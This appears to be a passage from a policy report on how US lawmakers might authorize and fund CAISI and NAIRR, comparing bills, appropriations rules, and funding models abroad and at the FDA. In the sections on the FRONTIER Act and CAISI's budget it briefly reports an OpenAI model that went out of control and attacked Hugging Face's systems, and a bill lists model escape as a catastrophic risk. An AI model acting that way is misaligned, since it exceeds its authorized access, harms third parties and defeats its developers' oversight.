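The Senate's main alternative, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, emphasizes standards. Young introduced it in February 2026 with Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper. The bill would keep the center in NIST and give it the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. The center's 17 functions would include testing models by attacking them, cataloguing evaluation methods, identifying synthetic content and listing occupations that need AI training. It would also have to consult a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups at least once a quarter.

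Unlike H.R. 9363, the bill has no process for testing agreements, though the center could assess systems using information that companies volunteered. Only the company and the center could see material that the company labeled confidential. The center could share combined results with other agencies after removing identifying details, but these might be of little use to an intelligence agency worried about a particular model. The bill would give the director no new enforcement power.

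Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went much further in June. Their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft, would move CAISI out of NIST and place it directly under the Commerce Secretary. It would give the center 27 duties and authorize $100 million a year for FY2027 to FY2029. The center could also charge auditors and the largest developers fees to recover its costs.

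CAISI's most important new duty would be to license independent verification organizations, private bodies that would audit frontier developers. CAISI would set the auditors' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, read their reports, and suspend or revoke licences. The auditors would check whether a developer had followed the act and whether its precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to cause this harm in a way the draft specifies, such as by helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

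The draft would move CAISI closer to being a regulator. CAISI could refer cases to the Attorney General, who could go to court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. But the draft repeats the rule that governments may not use a company's information to regulate it, and its definition of protected companies includes organizations that evaluate AI, which would seem to cover the auditors. Enforcement might then be based on an auditor's report that officials could not use for that purpose. Congress would need to settle that conflict before passing the text.

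The draft's dates differ from those in H.R. 9363. The section on the center would expire three years after enactment, so if it became law on 15 December 2026, it would expire on 15 December 2029. The last authorized fiscal year would have ended eleven weeks earlier, but the center could still spend money Congress had already appropriated.

| Proposal | Location | Main duties | Powers over companies | Money | End date |
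|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act, House committee version | NSF, probably with an outside operator | Connect researchers and teachers with computing, data, models and training | None over AI developers; NSF may charge users fees | No sum | None |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, committee version | NIST | Test models under voluntary agreements, assess foreign systems, support voluntary standards | None | $20 million a year, FY2027 to FY2032 | Five years after enactment |
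| Future of AI Innovation Act | NIST | Develop voluntary best practices, testing methods and security tools | No new enforcement power | No sum in the section on the center | None in the section on the center |
| Great American AI Act draft | Commerce Department, under the Secretary | Evaluate models, advise the government, license and supervise outside auditors | Discipline auditors, refer cases to the Attorney General, charge fees | $100 million a year, FY2027 to FY2029, plus fees | Three years after enactment for the section on the center |

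### Limits on state AI laws

The Great American AI Act draft also contains a section on NAIRR, so it could have given both bodies a statute at once. But it combined them with a far more disputed measure, a three-year preemption under which federal law would override state laws on developing AI models. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes the combination as an attempt both to codify existing programmes and to set a national approach to AI.

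Supporters of such a package hope that each side will accept something it dislikes to get something it wants. For example, a company that wants one national rule might accept audits, and a legislator who wants a stronger CAISI might accept limits on the states. But opponents of one part could block all of it. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), even though Trahan had helped write it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes another critic who welcomed the attempt but wanted states to "continue to lead on AI protections".

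An earlier proposal to freeze state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. A package also has to go through more committees. The House science committee can handle a bill about NSF or NIST largely by itself, but penalties on companies and limits on state law usually involve the energy and commerce or judiciary committees as well.

Three weeks after the draft appeared, the science committee approved separate bills for CAISI and NAIRR that placed no limits on the states. In July Obernolte put the rules for developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. It would set uniform national standards for audits, transparency and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according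 to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee vote in September. He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems because of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

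Separating the bills made the committee votes easy, which suggests that the dispute over state laws had been a real obstacle. It was probably not the only one, since the CREATE AI Act had failed to pass in the previous Congress, before it was joined to this package. As of September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB2385* still listed the June committee vote as the bill's latest action, although 26 Democrats and nine Republicans had sponsored it. The bill had little or no organized opposition, but House leaders had not held a floor vote on it.

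### The annual defence bill

A separate bill needs its own time on the floor, and in the Senate a few determined opponents can use up days of it. Sponsors of small, popular bills therefore often try to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act, a version of which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. A member who dislikes one added section would have to hold up the whole defence bill to stop it. The leaders of the committees responsible for the subject must usually agree to the addition, so a unanimous committee vote helps.

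Congress has passed AI legislation as part of a defence bill before. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which all the House texts would amend, was one division of that year's defence bill. Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. An AI research bill alone would probably not have won the two-thirds majority in both houses needed to override a veto.

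*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill for FY2027. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Its nine divisions include a State Department act, a water projects act and the Fix Our Forests Act, so its drafters were willing to include other committees' bills.

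Unlike the AI initiative in 2020, neither NAIRR nor CAISI has its own division in the defence bill. Neither appears in the headings of the title on defence research, where the only heading that mentions AI is for a pilot programme to secure the data in AI systems. A shorter provision could still be elsewhere, most likely in the final division, "Other Matters", so the headings alone do not show whether the bill omits them. If it does, and Congress does not pass the NAIRR and CAISI bills separately before its term ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce both.

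## Authorization, appropriation and the money a US body receives

Passing the CAISI and NAIRR bills would not give either body any money. The CAISI bill only authorizes $20 million a year, and NIST could not spend it without an appropriation, which Congress normally has to pass every year. CAISI and NAIRR already receive appropriations without having statutes of their own. The Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress, still has a statute but has had no operating money since 1995.

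### From the president's request to a signed act

A federal budget takes well over a year to prepare, so agencies work on several at once. In June 2026, NIST was spending its FY2026 money, Congress was considering the FY2027 budget and officials were preparing the one for FY2028 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). NIST first sends a proposal to the Commerce Department, which adjusts it to the administration's priorities and passes it to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. That office settles the figures, and the president sends Congress a request for the whole government.

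The president's budget request has no legal force. For FY2026, President Trump proposed cutting the science agencies by 24 to 57 per cent, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, an analysis of that year's spending bill. Congress rejected most of the cuts.

The House science committee writes the laws that authorize what NIST and NSF do, but the appropriations committees decide how much money each agency gets. Under a House rule, annual spending bills should not fund anything that no law has authorized. The House often waives this rule, and the general statutes of NIST and NSF cover CAISI and NAIRR in any case.

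The House and Senate appropriations committees each draft a bill for Commerce, Justice and the science agencies. Negotiators then agree on a single text, which both houses must pass and the president must sign. For FY2026, the negotiators published their text on 5 January 2026, the House passed it by 397 votes to 28, and the Senate then passed it by 82 to 15. Trump signed it on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

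The act gives each agency a few large sums, or accounts. Most of the detail on dividing them is in a joint explanatory statement, which the negotiators publish with the bill. The FY2026 figures of $10 million for CAISI and $30 million for NAIRR both come from that statement.

An explanatory statement has less legal force than an act. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Indian Health Service was free to close a programme for disabled children that it had paid for out of a general appropriation. The Court also held that directions in committee reports do not legally bind an agency unless Congress puts them in the act. Agencies usually follow them anyway, because the same committees will decide their next budget.

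Congress tightened the rules somewhat for FY2026. Federal Budget IQ reports that agencies had to follow the directions in the explanatory statement and could not cut a programme listed there without the appropriations committees' approval. They also had to submit spending plans within 45 days, or by 9 March for an act signed on 23 January. A small body therefore gains some protection when the statement mentions it with a dollar amount. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, written for a separate FY2027 bill, defines a protected "program, project, and activity" as any item with a dollar amount in the act or its accompanying reports.

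### What "up to" and "no less than" do

"No less than" means the agency must spend at least the stated amount on the purpose and may spend more. "Up to" means it may spend anything from nothing to the stated amount.

Both kinds of limit can apply to the same appropriation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), a draft bill for FY2027, would give the International Trade Administration $590 million. The agency would have to spend at least $16.4 million of that on enforcing certain import duties on Chinese goods, and could spend no more than $294,300 on official hospitality abroad.

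Appropriations also have expiry dates. In the same draft, the trade agency would have one year to commit most of its money, but until September 2028 to commit $102 million. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau would have no deadline for spending $94 million. A longer period helps a body whose work is hard to schedule, such as one that tests models when companies finish them. NIST seems to have this flexibility, since it carried $81 million in its research account from FY2025 into FY2026.

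### CAISI's budget for FY2026

Congress gave NIST $1,847.1 million for FY2026. Of this, $1,249.2 million went to the scientific and technical research account, which pays for CAISI. The rest went to manufacturing programmes and buildings. The research account included $405.3 million for projects that individual members of Congress requested, mostly outside NIST, leaving $843.9 million for the agency's own laboratories.

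From that laboratory money, the explanatory statement directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was to expand NIST's work through CAISI. NIST could therefore have complied by giving CAISI $2 million and spending $53 million on other AI research, but it would have had to go back to the committees to give CAISI $15 million from the appropriation.

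Supporters sometimes treat the ceiling as a guaranteed sum. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and 25 other organizations wrote to House appropriators to ask them to maintain and increase AI funding at NIST. Their letter (ARI, 2026) describes "$10 million allocated" to CAISI, leaving out the words "up to". The center does seem to have received the full amount. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it got $10 million in FY2026 and in each of the two years before.

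NIST's total budget rose by $690 million from FY2025, but $663 million of the new budget was for projects requested by members of Congress. Money for the laboratories, which includes CAISI's funding, fell by about $13 million, while CAISI's ceiling stayed the same.

### Relying on a loan

CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. Half of the loan plus the full appropriation gives the center about $15 million for FY2026, according to Transformer.

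The General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing, runs the fund mainly to help agencies replace old computer systems. An agency normally repays the money over several years, ideally from the new system's savings, but the fund's board can accept partial repayment. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records a $4.3 million transfer from the General Services Administration "for IT modernization" in FY2025 and none in FY2026. That transfer may have been the first part of CAISI's loan, although NIST does not link it to the loan. If it was, the loan's second year ended in September 2026.

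Testing AI models does not save NIST money the way a cheaper payroll system might, and CAISI does not charge companies for tests, so any repayment would probably have to come from later appropriations. If CAISI had to repay the full amount over five years, for example, it would owe $2 million a year. An appropriation of $10 million would then leave $8 million for work on which it had been spending $15 million. The actual repayment terms may be easier.

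Even if CAISI never had to repay anything, its budget would fall by a third when the loan ran out, unless Congress replaced the money. Temporary funds work well for a one-off purchase, such as a block of computing time, but poorly for hiring, because a manager who offers a permanent job has to expect to pay the salary in the third year too.

The loan let CAISI grow without waiting for Congress. The center's appropriation had not risen since FY2024, while companies had released many more capable models that it might want to test. The loan was probably better than no extra money, but it postponed the decision about how large the center should be.

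### When Congress is late

Congress often fails to finish its spending bills by 1 October, when the fiscal year begins. It can then pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that lets agencies keep spending for a few weeks or months, usually at the previous year's rate. These laws normally forbid agencies from starting new programmes. If Congress does not pass one, agencies without other money have to stop most of their work. This happened in the autumn of 2025, when the government shut down for 43 days, a record at the time.

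For FY2025, Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution instead of regular appropriations bills, which helps explain why CAISI's funding did not change from FY2024. A full-year continuing resolution also usually comes without a new explanatory statement, which gives agencies more freedom to move money within an account. This freedom could be a risk for a unit that Congress mentions only in the statement.

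Stopgaps do the most harm to a body that Congress wants to expand. Suppose legislators agreed to double CAISI's funding to $20 million but passed the act six months late. The center would have spent $5 million by then, at the old rate. To spend the remaining $15 million by the end of the year, it would have to spend three times as fast. It could save part of the money for the next year if the act allowed, but it would still have lost six months of hiring.

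### A statute without money and money without a statute

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. A board with equal numbers from each party oversaw the office, which produced about 750 studies on subjects from nuclear war to computer security. In 1995 a new Republican majority wanted to cut Congress's own costs and ended the office's funding, and the office closed that September.

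Congress did not repeal the 1972 act, so the office still exists in law. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to revive it, but Congress left the money out of that year's final spending law. Since the office's opponents won a single budget fight in 1995, its supporters have needed a new majority in both houses to bring it back.

By contrast, Congress provided $30 million for the NAIRR pilot in FY2026, although no act requires NSF to run NAIRR. The table shows that a body can have a mandate, money, both or neither.

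| | With money | Without money |
|---|---|---|
| **With its own statute** | NSF, created in 1950, with $8.75 billion for FY2026 | The Office of Technology Assessment since 1995 |
| **Without its own statute** | NAIRR, with $30 million for FY2026, and CAISI, with up to $10 million | NAIRR in early 2023, when it was only a task force's recommendation |

A statute can still help a body in a budget dispute, because it gives supporters an official figure to ask for and makes it harder for an agency to move the money elsewhere unnoticed. However, it cannot force a later Congress to provide the money, as NSF's recent budgets also show.

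### The CHIPS and Science Act shortfall

In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress authorized $81 billion for NSF over five years, enough to roughly double its annual budget by FY2027. Appropriations rose in the first year and then fell.

| Fiscal year | Authorized for NSF | Appropriated | Share of authorized sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion | 83% |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion | 58% |
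| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion | 54% |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.8 billion | 49% |
| 2027 | $18.9 billion | Not yet decided in mid-November 2026 | |

Over the first four years, NSF received about $25 billion less than the 2022 act had authorized. One reason was a 2023 agreement on the federal debt limit, which capped most annual spending for the next two years. The act did not require appropriators to meet its NSF targets, and doing so under the caps would have meant taking billions from other programmes.

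For FY2027 the president requested only $4.0 billion for NSF, 79 per cent below the authorized amount, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. NSF estimates that at this level it could fund 7 per cent of competitive proposals, down from 18 per cent. In 2021, before the CHIPS and Science Act, NSF's director told Congress that the agency could fund only half of the proposals that deserved support, according to the briefing.

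This record is a reason for caution about the sums in the AI bills. If appropriators gave CAISI the same share of its authorization that NSF received in FY2026, a $20 million authorization would produce just under $10 million, about what the center gets now. The comparison is rough, because appropriators can find another $10 million much more easily than another $9 billion. Still, anyone who wants a larger CAISI has to persuade the appropriations committees as well as the science committee.

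### Ten, twenty or a hundred million dollars

For FY2027 the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget by $16 million, to about $27 million. That is more than the $20 million a year in the House bill but far less than the $100 million Obernolte proposed in committee.

At the July hearing, Obernolte said the sum "truly needed when the dust settles" would be closer to $100 million a year. He said CAISI's work was more urgent after OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said it had to recruit people who could earn much more in private companies, perhaps by bringing them into government for limited periods. FedScoop does not report that he endorsed a figure.

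NIST's request would add 34 posts for $16.1 million, or about $470,000 a post. That is far more than an ordinary federal salary, so it presumably includes computing, contractors and other costs. As a rough estimate, $20 million would support about 42 posts at the same rate, and $100 million about 210. A center that tested more models for longer might need to spend more on computing and less on staff.

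Hiring would also take time. NIST expected the 34 new posts to provide only 25 full-time years of work in FY2027, probably because recruits would start partway through the year. A sudden rise to $100 million could give CAISI more money than it could spend well, particularly if Congress kept the bill's limit on specially paid experts.

#### The rule behind the $20 million

House procedure partly determined the bill's figure. Transformer reports that a House rule bars bills from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. Two people familiar with the talks said the rule had kept larger amendments from being formally introduced. Roll Call and FedScoop differ slightly, reporting that Obernolte offered his $100 million amendment and then withdrew it.

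Transformer does not name the rule. The House's standing rules do not generally cap the amount a bill can authorize, so this was more likely a condition that the majority's leaders set for bringing bills to the floor. That would explain Babin's worry that the wrong figure could hold the bill back, since a committee could approve a larger sum and the leaders could then decline to schedule a vote.

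The bill would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI, $7 million less than the administration requested for FY2027. Appropriators could still provide the larger amount, since the House can waive its objections to spending above an authorized level. But opponents could cite the center's statute as a reason to hold its budget to $20 million.

### The figures for FY2027

The administration's documents differ slightly on the CAISI request. The science committee's briefing gives a new total of $27 million, while Gates and Szakal give an increase from $11 million to $28 million. The difference seems to come from about $0.9 million for inflation, which NIST's presentation includes in CAISI's increase and the briefing does not. Both start from about $11 million, and neither explains why this is about $1 million above the FY2026 ceiling.

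About $11 million of the increase would pay for testing American and foreign systems for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. Another $5 million would pay for research and "publishing of evaluations of frontier models". The administration made this request in April 2026, two months before officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports.

The president proposed the increase for CAISI within a much smaller NIST budget of $854 million, less than half of the FY2026 total. Projects requested by members of Congress account for most of the difference, but NIST would also cut its measurement work in quantum technology from $90 million to $62 million and in biotechnology from $57 million to $38 million. CAISI would gain staff while some other NIST scientists, including people who might help it assess biological risks, would lose funding.

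| | FY2026 enacted | President's FY2027 request | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | $1.85 billion | $0.85 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| NSF | $8.75 billion | $4.0 billion | $7.0 billion | $8.8 billion |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | $27 million to $28 million | No separate figure in summary | No separate figure in summary |

The House figures come from the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, a summary of the bill that the committee approved in May. The bill's total for NIST is well above the president's request, but most of the difference would go to members' projects and a manufacturing programme. Gates and Szakal calculate that NIST's laboratories would get $725 million, slightly less than the president requested and 14 per cent less than in FY2026. If the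 House total became law, NIST could expand CAISI only by taking more money from its other research.

The House bill would cut NSF's budget by 20 per cent. *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026), by COSSA, an association that represents social scientists, notes that the committee's report also directs NSF to give priority to AI and quantum computing and encourages it to form more partnerships with companies. This guidance could protect NAIRR from a cut to the agency as a whole, but it does not guarantee NAIRR a particular amount of money.

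The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was much slower, releasing this bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. COSSA reports that the committee had hoped to begin work on its bills in June. According to the committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summary, NSF would keep roughly its current budget. NIST would receive $1.1 billion, less than the House total, though the two figures may treat members' projects differently.

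Neither committee's summary gives a separate figure for NAIRR, which received $30 million for FY2026. The science committee's briefing lists a request of $655 million for AI across NSF, less than the agency planned to spend in FY2025, but does not give NAIRR's share. The House and Senate bills differed by $1.8 billion on NSF's total, and the two chambers still had to agree on that total before they could settle NAIRR's share in a final explanatory statement.

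## Other ways to pay for a safety institute

CAISI's supporters have to secure its funding every year. A government could instead set an institute's budget for several years, charge the companies whose models the institute tests, or accept gifts and borrowed staff. Four criteria help in comparing these methods. Funding is predictable if managers know what they can spend in three years, and adequate if it covers the staff and computing the work requires. The institute is independent if no company it tests can cut off its funding, and accountable if legislators can see where the money goes and stop it when they are dissatisfied.

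### Multi-year budgets in Britain and Canada

Britain's Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time in a spending review. In the 2025 review, it set day-to-day budgets until 2028-29 and capital budgets until 2029-30 (financial years run from April to March). Each department then divides its total among its programmes. UK AISI's allocation runs to 2029-30, presumably because British budget rules count research as capital spending.

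Parliament still votes on the money one year at a time, through requests called estimates, but a government with a majority hardly ever loses these votes. The House of Commons last rejected an estimate in 1919. British managers can therefore plan around a spending review with some confidence, whereas in the United States Congress may ignore the president's budget request.

In April 2023, UK ministers announced £100 million for the task force that became UK AISI, as a starting sum rather than an annual budget. When they set up the institute that November, they promised to keep funding it at the task force's 2024-25 level for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money.

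In the 2025 review the institute received £240 million, part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October the science department, which then housed the institute, published yearly figures of £66 million for 2025-26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The often-quoted £66 million therefore has an official source, but it covers only the year that ended in March 2026, while the institute's website presents it as the funding for every year.

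A multi-year budget can still leave an institute short of money. DSIT intended the £60 million to maintain current operations, but it is 9 per cent less than the year before. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029-30 will buy what about £57 million buys in 2026-27.

Ministers seem to have decided that the settlement was too small. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) lists the sum among the measures in the Budget, which followed four days later. The announcement does not specify a period for the funding. If it were spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year.

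Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the £120 million to $161 million, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. The table uses that rate to compare UK AISI with CAISI in FY2026. CAISI had $10 million from Congress that year, or about $15 million including its loan.

| UK AISI's budget | In dollars | Compared with CAISI's $10 million | Compared with CAISI's $15 million |
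|---|---|---|---|
| £66 million (2025-26) | $89 million | 8.9 times | 5.9 times |
| £60 million (2026-27 plan) | $81 million | 8.1 times | 5.4 times |
| £100 million (if the new money covers three years) | $134 million | 13.4 times | 8.9 times |

Estimates of the gap differ mostly because they use different baselines. Transformer counts the loan and puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, claimed a ratio of ten to one in a statement reproduced in the Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026). That was a little high even with the loan left out. If Congress gave CAISI the $27 million the administration requested for FY2027, UK AISI's planned £60 million would be about three times as much.

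The British arrangement makes funding more predictable but does not guarantee it. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomed the first multi-year research budget since 2022 because it makes planning easier. But DSIT describes its figures as "a guide" and keeps the right to move money away from work that underperforms. In 2025-26 it transferred a net £65 million to other departments, according to its memorandum on that year's supplementary estimates. The government then abolished DSIT. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganization takes a year, which he called "an eternity in AI", according to Computer Weekly.

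Ministers can cut off this money, though no company can. Legislators have little control over it because Parliament votes on large departmental totals, and the institute is a small part of one. A member who thought the institute was wasting its £60 million could question a minister about it but could hardly vote against that sum alone.

Canada has made a smaller commitment of the same kind. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) puts the initial budget at C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million (roughly US$7 million) a year, which is less than CAISI receives from Congress. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* puts the institute's contribution to a joint research programme with UK AISI at $1 million, which is a tenth of an average year's budget. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety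 measures* reports that a new national strategy adds another C$50 million. Multi-year funding lets Canada's institute plan ahead, although its budget has been small for most of its life.

Congress could do the same for CAISI. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department about $50 billion for the semiconductor industry, in yearly installments through FY2026 that required no further votes. The same act only authorized funding for NSF. Legislators are usually reluctant to give up yearly control over spending, and in 2022 they did so for factories that take years to build. A three-year appropriation of $60 million would give CAISI's managers enough certainty to hire permanent staff, while still requiring them to return to Congress for funding within a few years.

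### How drug-approval fees work

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale, is the most familiar American example of a regulator that charges the companies it examines. By the early 1990s its reviews often took two years or more, and it could not afford enough reviewers. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992.

Congress renews the fees every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with drug companies over how much they will pay in total and what the agency will do in return, chiefly how quickly it will finish its reviews. It also consults patients and other groups, then sends the agreement to Congress. Congress can change the agreement but has a strong reason to pass something before the fees lapse. The current law runs until September 2027.

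The FDA then sets fees each year to raise the agreed total. About a fifth comes from applications and the rest from an annual charge on approved products. In FY2026 a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data, and about $442,000 for each product covered by the annual charge. For most new drugs, the FDA aims to complete 90 per cent of ordinary reviews within ten months of accepting the application, and 90 per cent of priority reviews within six.

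Industry fees supply a little under half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of what it spends on human drugs. Congress keeps some control, because the FDA can collect and spend the fees only as appropriations acts allow. Congress's own contribution must also stay above a set floor for the FDA to use the fees, so that they add to public money instead of replacing it. Fees don't fully protect the agency from a budget crisis. During the shutdown in the autumn of 2025, it used leftover fees to continue existing reviews but could not accept new applications that required a fee.

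### What the fees did to speed and safety

In *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, examined the first decade and found that the typical approval time for standard drugs had roughly halved. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from about 3.1 to 3.5 per cent, but so few were withdrawn in either period that the difference could easily be due to chance.

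Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to weigh the two effects in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*. They estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even when they blamed the fees for all the harm from drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew, they estimated a loss of about 56,000 years.

But the money and the deadlines arrived together, and they may have had different effects. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) found that reviews sped up as the agency hired more staff, whoever paid for them, so Congress could probably have achieved much of the gain with ordinary appropriations. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last weeks before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, or to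 need serious warnings added, than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the danger came less from the companies' money than from the deadlines the agency promised them.

There is less evidence on independence, because nobody can observe what the same reviewers would have decided if public money had funded their work. The clearest sign of influence is that for the first ten years the FDA could spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on watching for harm after drugs went on sale, which the companies had less reason to want. Congress removed the last limits on spending fees this way in 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx had turned out to cause heart attacks.

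### What would change for an AI institute

A drug company pays regulatory fees because it cannot sell a drug without approval. An AI developer can release a model without any test by CAISI, so charging for voluntary tests would give it a reason to stop volunteering. CAISI would lose both the fee and the chance to test the model. Congress could avoid this by charging every large developer, whether or not it agreed to testing. Developers might then volunteer more readily, since they would get something for their money.

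The number of payers also matters. Hundreds of companies pay drug fees, and the FDA could lose any one of them without much trouble, whereas CAISI has testing agreements with five American developers. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US bank regulator, was funded by fees from the savings banks it oversaw, and the largest, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15 per cent of its revenue. A Senate investigation found that between 2004 and 2008 the office's examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank, but the office did not force it to fix them. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. The fees were only one possible reason for the office's leniency, but CAISI would depend more on a developer that paid one-fifth of its budget than the office did on Washington Mutual.

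Some of an institute's work has no obvious payer. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, did not ask CAISI to examine its model and would have no reason to pay for the assessment. Research on better tests benefits everyone, including companies too small to charge. American developers would have to cover these costs through a general levy, and they could reasonably ask why they should pay for the government's intelligence on their competitors.

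A deadline would be a bigger concession for an AI institute than it was for the FDA. Developers want results in days or weeks, because they lose customers when a launch is delayed. If they negotiated a two-week limit in exchange for their fees, the institute might have to skip any test that took longer, such as an experiment on whether novices can make progress on a biological weapon with a model's help.

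### Proposals to charge developers

Legislators have started to propose such charges, including the fees in the Great American AI Act draft. An early version of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, would have let a new state office charge developers when they certified that they had followed its safety rules. Legislators removed the office before passing the bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed. New York has gone further with its RAISE Act, which, as amended in 2026, provides for an office within the state's financial regulator and makes large frontier developers share the office's costs.

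The largest online platforms and search engines in the European Union already pay a levy for their own supervision by the European Commission, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. No company has to pay more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide annual net income. The cap protects companies that cannot afford the fee, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users pays nothing in a year when it makes a loss, and profitable companies make up the difference. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled them because the Commission had set out its method for calculating them in the wrong kind of legal act. An AI levy with the same cap could raise nothing from a leading developer that spent all its revenue on computing.

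In the United States, CAISI would probably need new legislation to impose a levy. Agencies can charge for a service that benefits the person who pays, and NIST already sells instrument calibrations and reference materials on that basis. A charge on a developer that has not requested a service looks more like a tax, which only Congress can impose.

### Gifts, foundations and borrowed staff

A federal agency that receives outside money must normally pass it to the Treasury, unless a law lets the agency keep it. One such law lets the Commerce Secretary accept gifts to support the department's work, so a donor could legally pay for some of CAISI's work. Congress has also created charities that raise private money for particular agencies, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the FDA. In 2024 members of Congress proposed a similar charity for NIST, called the Foundation for Standards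 and Metrology.

Such a foundation can hire people and sign contracts faster than an agency can, but its good reputation can also hide a conflict of interest. In 2018 NIH stopped a $100 million trial of whether moderate drinking protects the heart. Beer and liquor companies had pledged about two-thirds of the cost through the agency's foundation, and an internal inquiry found that NIH staff had privately sought their support while planning the study. The foundation's rules were meant to keep donors away from the research, but the contacts took place before those rules applied.

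Charitable money can also be tied to the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, but it controls OpenAI and owns a large part of it. Coefficient Giving is one of the largest funders of AI safety research, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A safety institute would have to check where a donor's wealth came from as well as whether the donor was a company.

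Gifts are hard to rely on for salaries, because a donor can lose interest. An endowment would solve that problem, but an institute that spent 4 per cent of its endowment each year would need $2.5 billion to produce $100 million. An endowed institute would also escape almost all of the legislature's yearly scrutiny. Donations suit separate projects better. UK AISI's Alignment Project, a joint research fund, began with £15 million and partners including Anthropic and Amazon (Greenberg, *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project*). It now has up to £27 million, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If a partner left, the fund would make fewer grants, but the institute could still test models.

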